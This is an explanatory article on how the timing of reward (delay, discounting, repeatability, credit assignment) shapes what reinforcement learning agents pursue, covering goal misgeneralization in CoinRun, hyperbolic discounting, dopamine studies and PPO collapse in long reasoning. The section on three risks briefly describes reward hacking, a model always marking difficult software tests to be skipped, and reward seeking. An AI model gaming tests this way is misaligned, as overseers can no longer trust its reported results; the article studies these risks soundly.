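# How the timing of reward shapes what reinforcement learning agents pursue

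## Rewards, returns and learned motivation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent) takes actions that change its surroundings (the environment), and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, especially since 2022, to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions and solve problems.

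Designers choose when an agent receives a reward as well as how large it is. They can reward the agent immediately or only at the end of a long task, and they can count late rewards at full weight or at a fraction of it. They can let the agent collect the same reward repeatedly or only once, or make the reward shrink with use. These choices may change what the agent learns to do, even when the designers want the same behavior in every case.

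### States, actions and returns

*A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a toy problem. An agent has to cross a frozen lake, a grid of sixteen squares, without falling into a hole. The square it stands on is its state. It has four actions, one for each direction, but the ice can be slippery, so trying to move right sometimes takes it somewhere else. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

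An episode is one run of the task, after which the agent starts again. Here, it is one attempt at the crossing, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls in. When a task has no natural ending, or takes too long to reach one, researchers end the episode after a maximum number of steps.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually weighted less:

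G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An action can increase the immediate reward but lower the return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that works as a flying phone mast. Hovering over a crowd earns it a high reward until its battery dies, while flying off to recharge earns less at first but may earn more overall.

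Value is the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking an action in that state. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state. Suppose an agent on the square beside the goal reaches it six times out of ten under its present policy. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and we ignore discounting, that square has a value of 0.6. If the agent reaches the goal nine times out of ten when it moves right, moving right has a value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.3.

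The same terms apply somewhat loosely to language models. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the state is the prompt and the action is the completion, which is the model's reply. One reward covers the whole reply, although the model writes it piece by piece. In this kind of training, an episode is the text that shares a reward.

### How a reward changes the agent

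Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models, work on the policy directly. After the agent has taken action a in state s, they change the network like this:

Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for the network's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. πθ(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action. The whole term after the dot is a direction: it is the way to nudge the parameters so that this action becomes more likely in this state. A(s, a) is the advantage, and it settles how hard to push and which way. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Nobody hands the training system the true advantage, so it has to make an estimate, often with the help of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict value.

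In one of Bista's examples, a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the agent picks the second action, the formula changes the raw scores from which the network computes these probabilities. With a step size of 1, an advantage of +1 moves the probabilities to about 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18, and an advantage of +2 moves them to about 0.08, 0.82 and 0.10. An advantage of −1 lowers the second action's probability to about 0.32 and raises the other two. An advantage of zero leaves all three unchanged, however large the reward was, so an agent that expects 10 and gets 10 does not change its policy.

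The reward enters this calculation only as part of a multiplier. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents nevertheless come to pursue reward itself.

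### Motivation, and the agent that ran right

A motivation, as the word is used here, is a disposition that an observer infers from what an agent does when conditions change. An agent can have motivations in this sense even if training only makes actions more or less likely. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the word in much the same way in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. For them, describing an AI system as having motivations means offering a model of its inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. They don't claim that anything inside the system is structured like a motivation, and they count even simple tendencies, such as closing every bracket in a piece of code, as motivations.

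The standard illustration of why changed conditions matter is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else was rewarded. After the agents had become good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

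During training, "get the coin", "run right" and "reach the end wall" all described the agent equally well, because each led to the same moves and so to the same 10 points at the same moment. The advantages and updates were therefore also the same. Nobody could have used the reward record to tell which of these motivations the agent had. Changing the timing of the reward would not have helped, since any delay or discount would have affected all three equally.

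Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as a description of what the agent pursues. To choose between the other two descriptions, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it, but the critic gave its highest value to the spot just in front of the wall. The policy had therefore learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", even though both were part of one agent trained on one reward.

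An agent's score alone can be a misleading guide to what it pursues. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a crude baseline that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The trained agent probably ran into most of its coins without seeking them.

More varied training levels can fix the problem without any change to the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and their agent could then handle coins anywhere.

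Another of the 2021 experiments bears more directly on timing. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting keys earned no reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, but the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys, including those it didn't need, before it opened the last chest. This delayed its reward and gained it nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this is partly because success at collecting keys is more frequent than success at opening chests, and so easier to learn from. If they are right, an agent can come to pursue a frequent step on the way to a reward instead of the source of the reward.

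*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a serious objection to talk of learned motivation. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals among a model's internal states. That counts against anyone who claims to have found an agent's one true goal, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour. The objection is much weaker against a prediction such as "this agent will run past a coin in the middle of the level", which anybody with the game can check. A limitation of the modest definition is that an inferred motivation is only as reliable as the range of changes used to test it.

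### Four features of timing

Delay is the number of steps between an action and the reward it brings. The shortest safe route across the frozen lake takes six moves, so after a correct first move the agent must make five more to get the reward.

Discounting determines how much a given delay reduces a reward's weight. The delay is part of the task, while designers choose the discount factor, γ, for training. In the same task, a reward five steps away keeps 95% of its weight if γ is 0.99 and about 3% if γ is 0.5.

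Rewards also differ in repeatability, meaning whether the agent can collect them again. The agent in CoinRun can collect the coin only once, because reaching it ends the episode. Lambert describes a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 at every step while the room is within two degrees of the target, for as long as the episode lasts. A repeatable reward suits the thermostat because its purpose is to hold the temperature, but such rewards cause problems when the designers want the agent to move on.

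Lastly, a reward may shrink with use or familiarity. For example, a food patch may yield less on each visit, and a bonus for new sights may shrink as the agent sees them repeatedly.

Whether a reward repeats or fades depends on what the environment keeps track of. *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, from OpenAI's guide for newcomers, defines the reward as a function of the current state, the action and the next state, so earlier events can affect the reward only if the state records them. If a coin should give reward only once without ending the episode, the state has to show that the coin is gone. If a food patch should give less reward after each visit, the state has to include the number of visits or the amount of food left. A novelty bonus is harder to fit into this definition because it depends on what the agent has learned so far, so it can change during training even if the environment does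 not.

### Three risks

Compulsive repetition is repeatedly collecting a reward at the expense of the intended task. Myopia is giving no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon, either in the training objective or in what the trained agent pursues. Reward seeking is choosing actions because the agent believes they will earn reward, rather than to achieve the intended goal.

Reward seeking is easily confused with reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), mentions a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but the model may be doing it out of narrow habit, without any belief about the grader. A reward seeker, by contrast, may behave impeccably as long as it believes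 that good behaviour earns high reward.

### A button and a prize

An agent in a room might have a choice between pressing a button and walking to a prize. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0.5 now and at every further step that the agent keeps pressing, with no time limit. Walking to the prize gives a reward of 10 three steps from now and ends the episode.

| | Now | 1 step on | 2 steps on | 3 steps on | After that |
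|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 at every step, for ever |
| Walk to the prize | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nothing: the episode is over |

Suppose the designers want the agent to fetch the prize. The button gives the same immediate reward every time the agent presses it. The prize gives a reward twenty times as large, but it comes late and only once. Pressing the button leaves the room unchanged, so an agent that presses it now will face the same choice at the next step. Which option has the higher return depends on the discount factor, which the description doesn't specify.

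## Discounting: how much later rewards count

The return weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. This is called exponential discounting, and it is standard in reinforcement learning. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced a model of this kind in 1937 to describe how people value the future.

### The effective horizon

A discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite even when the rewards never stop. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its return is

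S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is S = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.99, the stream is worth 100, as much as a hundred undiscounted rewards of 1. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon.

The word "horizon" is a little misleading, because the weights fade gradually. When γ is close to 1, a reward at the effective horizon keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward five times as far away keeps less than 1%. The table gives the remaining share at three distances.

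| γ | Effective horizon | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has to be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer. The length of a horizon in ordinary time depends on how often the agent acts. A hundred steps is ten seconds for a program that makes ten moves a second, and more than three months for one that makes a single decision a day.

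γ can also be read as the probability that an agent survives each step, an interpretation used throughout *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019). An agent that doesn't discount but has a 1−γ chance of dying at each step will live to collect a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ. Its expected return is therefore the same as that of a discounting agent that faces no risk of dying. The effective horizon is then the agent's life expectancy in steps.

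A longer horizon can reduce the total reward an agent collects. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) had an agent collect 40 rewards in a grid world. They tried ten discount factors (γ) from 0.5 to 1 and judged them mainly by the total reward collected. When the rewards lay close together, the best γ was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps. When the rewards lay farther apart, the best γ was 0.969, or 32 steps. Making rewards rarer also favoured a higher γ. In a different task, with one large goal to reach, horizons from 32 to 512 steps all worked well.

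### Solving the button and the prize

In the room with the button and the prize, pressing for ever gives 0.5 at every step, and walking to the prize gives 10 after three steps. The two returns are

- button: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1−γ)
- prize: 10γ³

An agent that presses the button k times and then walks to the prize gets (1−γᵏ) times the return from pressing forever plus γᵏ times the return from walking immediately. This is a weighted average of the two returns, so no mixed plan can beat the better of the two.

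| γ | Press for ever | Walk to the prize | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.27 | Button |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Prize |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 4.22 | Prize |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.29 | Prize |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 8.57 | Button |
| 0.99 | 50.00 | 9.70 | Button |

The agent goes for the prize only when γ is between about 0.45 and 0.94. At lower values, it discounts the prize too heavily to walk to it, and at γ = 0.3 the prize is worth less than a single press. At higher values, such as 0.99, the agent is patient enough to walk, but it also gives so much weight to later presses that their endless small rewards are worth more than the one large prize, so it keeps pressing.

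Seeing an agent press the button therefore isn't enough to tell whether its γ was too low or too high. Putting the prize within immediate reach would help show which. At γ = 0.3 the best policy would then be to take the prize, since it is worth 10 and pressing is worth only 0.71, while at γ = 0.99 the best policy would still be to press, since pressing is worth 50.

The agent keeps pressing because γ is high and because taking the prize ends the episode, and with it all further reward. If the room instead reset after each prize and later rewards still counted, walking would earn 10 every four steps and would beat pressing at every γ above about 0.44. A time limit also changes the best plan. If the episode lasts 100 steps, γ is 1 and the agent can observe how many steps remain, the best plan is to press 96 times and walk during the last four steps, for a total of 58.

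### Raising γ towards 1

Raising γ can switch an agent's choice and then switch it back, so it doesn't always move the agent smoothly from impatient to patient behavior. Samiei and colleagues show this with an even smaller example. An agent chooses between a left branch that gives a reward of 10 now and a right branch that gives 0 now, 50 at the next step and −50 at the step after that. The right branch has a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

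At γ = 0.1 the agent goes left because the 50 hardly counts. At γ = 0.5 the 50 counts for 25 and the loss for only 12.5, so the agent goes right. At γ = 0.9 the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the agent goes left again. If we add up the rewards without discounting, the agent with γ = 0.5 does worst, because it gives up 10 for a branch whose total is zero.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that there is no limit to the number of such reversals. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of states, actions and rewards behind reinforcement learning.) In their construction, an agent can either take a reward of 1 immediately or follow a chain of rewards. The chain's return is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be set so that it crosses 1 at any chosen values of γ. In their example, the best choice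 switches when γ is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy eventually stops switching. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ from some threshold up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. For any two policies, the difference between their returns is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are only finitely many policies to compare, their ranking stays the same beyond some value of γ.

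In the branching example, the last crossing is at a discount factor of 0.72, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to go left. In the button room, the last crossing is at 0.94, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to press the button for ever. The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor is high enough, but that policy may be the one the designers wanted to avoid.

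Finding the threshold is harder than proving that it exists. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula that takes the number of states and the size and precision of the rewards and probabilities, and returns a value of γ above the threshold for every problem that fits those limits. For the button room, described with five states, this value is within about 10⁻⁸¹ of 1, although the true threshold is 0.94. The formula is extremely loose for an easy problem like this one because it has to cover the worst case.

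Setting γ as high as possible is not a practical way to avoid this problem, because it makes small differences in value hard to detect. At γ = 0.999 the button is worth 500, and wasting one step lowers that value by 0.5, or a thousandth. An agent that learns values by trial and error has to detect this difference despite any noise in its estimates. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point with a task whose average reward is 7 per step, which alone adds 700 to the value of every state at γ = 0.99. Limited numerical precision also causes problems. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a γ at or above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1.

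### Average reward

Designers can also drop the discount factor and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future:

g = limit, as T grows, of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)/(T + 1)

Pressing the button forever gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Walking to the prize gives an average of 0, because a single reward of 10, or even a million, averages to 0 over an endless future. An agent that waits a thousand steps before it starts pressing has the same average as one that starts at once. Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but the policy of waiting before pressing also has that average and is not Blackwell-optimal.

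A tiny change in a policy can abruptly change its long-run average reward. In the button room, a policy that always presses has an average of 0.5. A policy that presses with a probability of 99.9% at each step, and otherwise sets off for the prize, has an average of 0, because it will eventually set off and the reward will stop. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based training inefficient, since it works by small adjustments. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has a convenient structure, for example that an agent can always get back to where it was, though some of these assumptions are hard to check.

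### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

Under exponential discounting, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Experiments on people, monkeys, rats and pigeons suggest that animals discount differently. For them, an extra step reduces the weight by a much larger proportion when the reward is near than when it is far off. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic weight, 1/(1+kt) for a delay of t steps, where the positive number k sets how steep the curve is.

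Suppose k = 1 and an agent can choose a reward of 6 after one step or 10 after three. The 6 is worth 6/2 = 3 and the 10 is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent prefers the 6. Ten steps earlier, the same rewards are eleven and thirteen steps away. The 6 is then worth 6/12 = 0.5 and the 10 is worth 10/14, or about 0.71, so the agent prefers the 10.

An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference like this. It compares 6γ with 10γ³, and adding ten steps to both delays multiplies both values by γ¹⁰, which leaves their order unchanged. At any distance, it prefers the 10 if γ is above about 0.77 and the 6 if γ is lower. Robert Strotz, another economist, showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind with this consistency, provided the agent measures delays from the present moment.

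Fedus and colleagues illustrate human discounting with a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today. But if the choice is between a million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day.

This can be a rational response to uncertainty about risk, as the biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998. An agent that knows its chance of dying at each step should discount exponentially, as in the survival reading of γ. When an agent doesn't know how dangerous the world is, surviving for a long time suggests that the danger is low, so one more step adds little risk. If its prior beliefs about the danger follow an exponential distribution with mean k, a natural choice, its chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1+kt). Similarly, if the stranger's promise has held for 365 days, it will probably hold for one more.

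### Training agents to discount hyperbolically

The usual methods for learning values depend on exponential discounting. They update each prediction towards the reward received plus γ times the next prediction, which requires the same γ at every step. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't meet this requirement because its weights shrink by a different factor at each step. With k = 1, they fall by half over the first step of delay but by only one eleventh over the tenth.

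Fedus and colleagues got round this with a piece of calculus. If we average γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1, the result is 1/(1+t):

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t)

Hyperbolic discounting is equivalent to a weighted average of exponential discounting over different horizons. In one study, a single network learned values for several discount factors at once, each in the ordinary way, and a weighted sum of those values was used to approximate the hyperbolic value.

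They first tried this in Pathworld, where an agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and in each episode the agent faces an unknown risk of dying on the way. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single discount factor. The test favoured the hyperbolic agent because its assumed distribution of risk matched the true one. When the researchers drew the risk from a different distribution, the advantage nearly vanished, with an error of 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the single discount factor.

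The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned the same set of values and chose its actions with one fixed γ did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning about many horizons, which probably helped the network represent the game better, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the earlier agent was flawed because it chose its actions from the state alone, as if every moment were the start of the episode. In the example above, such an agent would head for the 10 but turn aside for the 6 when it was one step away. An onlooker might think the agent's goal had changed, though its rewards and discounting rule stayed the same.

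Their solution is to measure all delays from the start of the episode and to let the policy depend on the current step as well as the state. An agent that starts ten steps before the choice then multiplies the reward of 6 by 1/12 and the reward of 10 by 1/14 throughout the episode, so it sticks to its plan. In their tests, this agent learned faster and reached higher returns than the earlier method, and the gains carried over to Atari games.

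The same work combines discounting with attitudes to risk. An agent on a small grid picks one of six targets, and the more distant ones take longer to reach. With γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent does best to choose the second target, which gives a reward of 70 or nothing with equal chances. With hyperbolic discounting, it should choose the nearer first target, which gives 40 or nothing. For a strongly risk-averse agent, hyperbolic discounting instead moves the best choice farther away, from the fourth target, which gives a certain 20, to the sixth and most distant one, which gives 40 or 30. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than exponential ones at first and more slowly later, so they favour rewards that are very close or very far. Calling an agent "more patient" is therefore ambiguous unless the distance is specified.

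### Does γ express a preference?

One view is that the discount factor reflects what the designers want. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans was the first to derive discounted utility from axioms, which are basic conditions on a person's preferences. One axiom, stationarity, roughly means that delaying all the options equally should not change how the person ranks them. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, they discount the future at a constant rate, and γ is a property of their preferences.

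Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this carries over to agents that act under uncertainty. Seven axioms of rational planning led to a more general rule:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected U of the next state)

U is the utility of taking action a in state s, R is a reward, and Γ replaces the fixed discount factor γ, which is a special case of it. Γ can vary with the state and action, and can even exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

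Pitis uses an agent that walks forever along a cliff to show what a fixed γ cannot capture. The cliff has a low, a middle and a high path, and the agent can jump down but never climb back up. The designer values a lifetime on the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and also assigns values to some routes that change paths. These values satisfy all seven axioms. But if we set γ = 0.9 and work out rewards that fit the best behaviour, the high path gets a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order, and no other fixed γ corrects this.

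Choosing the rewards to suit γ partly fixes this. For any γ, some rewards give the best policy its correct value, so the mismatch would never show in the behavior of an agent that follows that policy. But real agents rarely find the best policy, and these rewards may rank suboptimal policies wrongly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) continues this line of work with an axiom that allows the discount to vary and includes no discounting as one case.

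Many engineers instead treat γ as a setting that makes training work. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and defines how good a policy is, while the algorithm uses the planning factor to find a policy. The two should be equal if the agent knows its environment perfectly. But if it has only a rough model from limited data, planning with a lower factor can produce a policy that scores better by the evaluation factor.

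Their explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. At γ = 0 the agent just takes the largest immediate reward, and assuming no ties, only one policy can be optimal however the environment works. As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be optimal, depending on where actions lead. With 10 states and 2 actions the number grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. With more candidates, there is more chance that a bad one looks good in a small sample. They prove a limit on the resulting loss:

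loss ≤ R·(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor and R the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

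Experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems agreed with this. The evaluation factor was 0.99, but the best planning factor was on average well below that at every amount of data tested. The best planning factor rose as the amount of data increased. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, so it isn't suitable for choosing γ. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing candidate values on held-out data instead.

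Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for the common methods of learning values. Lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ gives the same sequence of updates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates,

(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) · V(s)²

together with some rescaling of the rewards and the learning rate. V(s) is the network's estimate of the value of state s. A penalty of this kind is called a regulariser, and it stops a network from fitting noise. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value.

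They also trained simulated robots on limited experience and scored them without discounting. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 was best, and with less experience, lower values generally did better. An ordinary penalty on the network's weights sometimes helped as much as lowering γ, or more, which supports the idea that γ acted as a regulariser. Lowering γ helps less when the data cover some states much more than others. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) add in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see the whole state.

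The engineers' results explain why a designer who cares about the distant future may still train with a modest γ. But the choice still affects what the agent learns to pursue, because training reinforces whatever has the higher return under the γ in use, whatever the reason for choosing it. Suppose the designers of the button room set the evaluation factor at 0.99 but train with 0.9 only to reduce noise. An agent that learns the best policy at 0.9 will walk to the prize, even though pressing the button is worth about five times as much at 0.99.

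## Delayed rewards and the assignment of credit

A discount factor sets how much a late reward counts, but the agent must still work out which earlier actions to reinforce, a problem called credit assignment. An agent that wanders across the frozen lake in twenty moves gets a single reward of 1 at the end. Some of the moves helped, some did nothing, and some took it needlessly close to a hole. Credit assignment gets harder as the delay grows, because more actions could have contributed to the reward.

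### The temporal-difference error

Most methods deal with delay by learning to predict. After each step, the critic compares its earlier prediction with the reward that came plus its new prediction. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ is the state it reached, and r is the reward for the step. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. The critic then corrects its prediction by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

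V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The critic can do this at every step without waiting for the end of the episode, because it uses V(s′) as an estimate of all the rewards still to come.

Suppose each trial starts with a light, and a reward of 1 always arrives three steps later. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the critic start by predicting 0 everywhere. The table gives the TD error at each step and the value the critic predicts at the light when the trial begins.

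| Trial | Error at the light | 1 step on | 2 steps on | At the reward | Value predicted at the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the first trial, the only error occurs when the reward arrives. The critic raises its prediction for that step to 0.5, so on the second trial the preceding step turns out better than expected. The error moves back one step per trial and reaches the light on the fourth. By trial 20, the critic predicts the whole reward as soon as the light comes on, and the errors have almost disappeared.

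The reward on trial 20 is as large as it was on trial 1, but it no longer changes the critic's estimates. It no longer changes the policy either, because the policy's update uses the TD error as a rough estimate of the advantage. The agent still performs the actions that lead to the reward, because nothing makes them less likely. Removing the reward would make the error at the last step −1, and learning would start again in the opposite direction. An agent may therefore keep collecting a reward long after it has stopped learning from it.

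### Dopamine

Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the brain. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected drop of juice. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes how, after training, they respond instead to the earliest cue that predicts the juice. This response persists because the animal can't tell when the cue will come.

Researchers have found it harder to show that the response moves back gradually, as the error does in the table. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reported that in mice the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow, a pattern that simple TD models don't easily explain. *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) did report the gradual shift in mice, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release.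 Researchers still argue about how well TD learning describes what animals do.

The brain also seems to use many discount factors at once. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They then fitted a discount factor to each of 50 dopamine neurons. The average was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron with the average discount factor would give a reward three seconds away 18% of its full weight, compared with 4% for a neuron one standard deviation below the average and 46% for a neuron one standard deviation above. Exponential discounting fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting did. Animals' hyperbolic choices could come from combining the signals of many neurons that each discount exponentially,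 much as Fedus and colleagues combined exponentially discounted values in their artificial agent.

Having several discount factors lets a learner distinguish a small early reward from a large late one. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 4 after three steps are both worth 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.9 and 2.9. Masset and colleagues were able to use the neurons' combined responses to an odour to estimate when the water would come. They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, and the discount factors in the two tasks were moderately correlated, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the cell.

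### Eligibility traces and advantage estimation

In the example with the light, credit moved back one step per trial. With a delay of a thousand steps, the first action would get no credit until trial 1,001. Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state the agent visits gets a mark of 1, which is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where the trace parameter λ is a number from 0 to 1. When an error occurs, the critic corrects its predictions for all the marked states in proportion to their marks. With λ = 0.9, the first reward raises the prediction at the light by 0.36.

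Generalised advantage estimation uses the same idea to train the policy. It estimates the advantage of the action at step t by adding up the TD errors from that step on:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the TD error at step t, so its accuracy depends on the critic's. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the return the agent received minus the value the critic predicted at step t. Errors in those later predictions then have no effect, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Lowering λ from 1 reduces this randomness but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

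λ is easy to confuse with γ, since the formula multiplies them together. But γ is part of the definition of the return, while λ only affects how the training system estimates the advantage. If the critic were perfect, any λ would give the right answer on average. With a poor critic, a low λ works much like a short horizon.

The difference matters for language models, which write their replies in tokens (words or pieces of words). If λ is 0.95 and γ is 1, a reward that comes 100 tokens later keeps 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its weight in the direct signal. The objective doesn't discount the reward, but an early token can get much credit for it only if the critic has learned to predict it.

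### PPO and long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and often only the answer earns a reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update, with γ = 1 and the usual λ = 0.95. The model got 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its replies soon became much shorter, and its scores fell.

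The program that checked the answers ignored the reasoning, so it did not favour short replies. The researchers traced the problem to the critic. Following common practice, they had initialised it as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished replies. Such a network tends to give unfinished replies low scores, especially when little of the reply has been written. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a reply went on, even when the model's chances of being right had not changed.

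If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token for no good reason, each TD error is 0.01 too high. With λ = 0.95, these errors add about 0.2 to the advantage of a token with a hundred more tokens to come, but only about 0.01 to that of a token just before the end. Training thus reinforced early tokens for being early, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that this was why the replies shrank.

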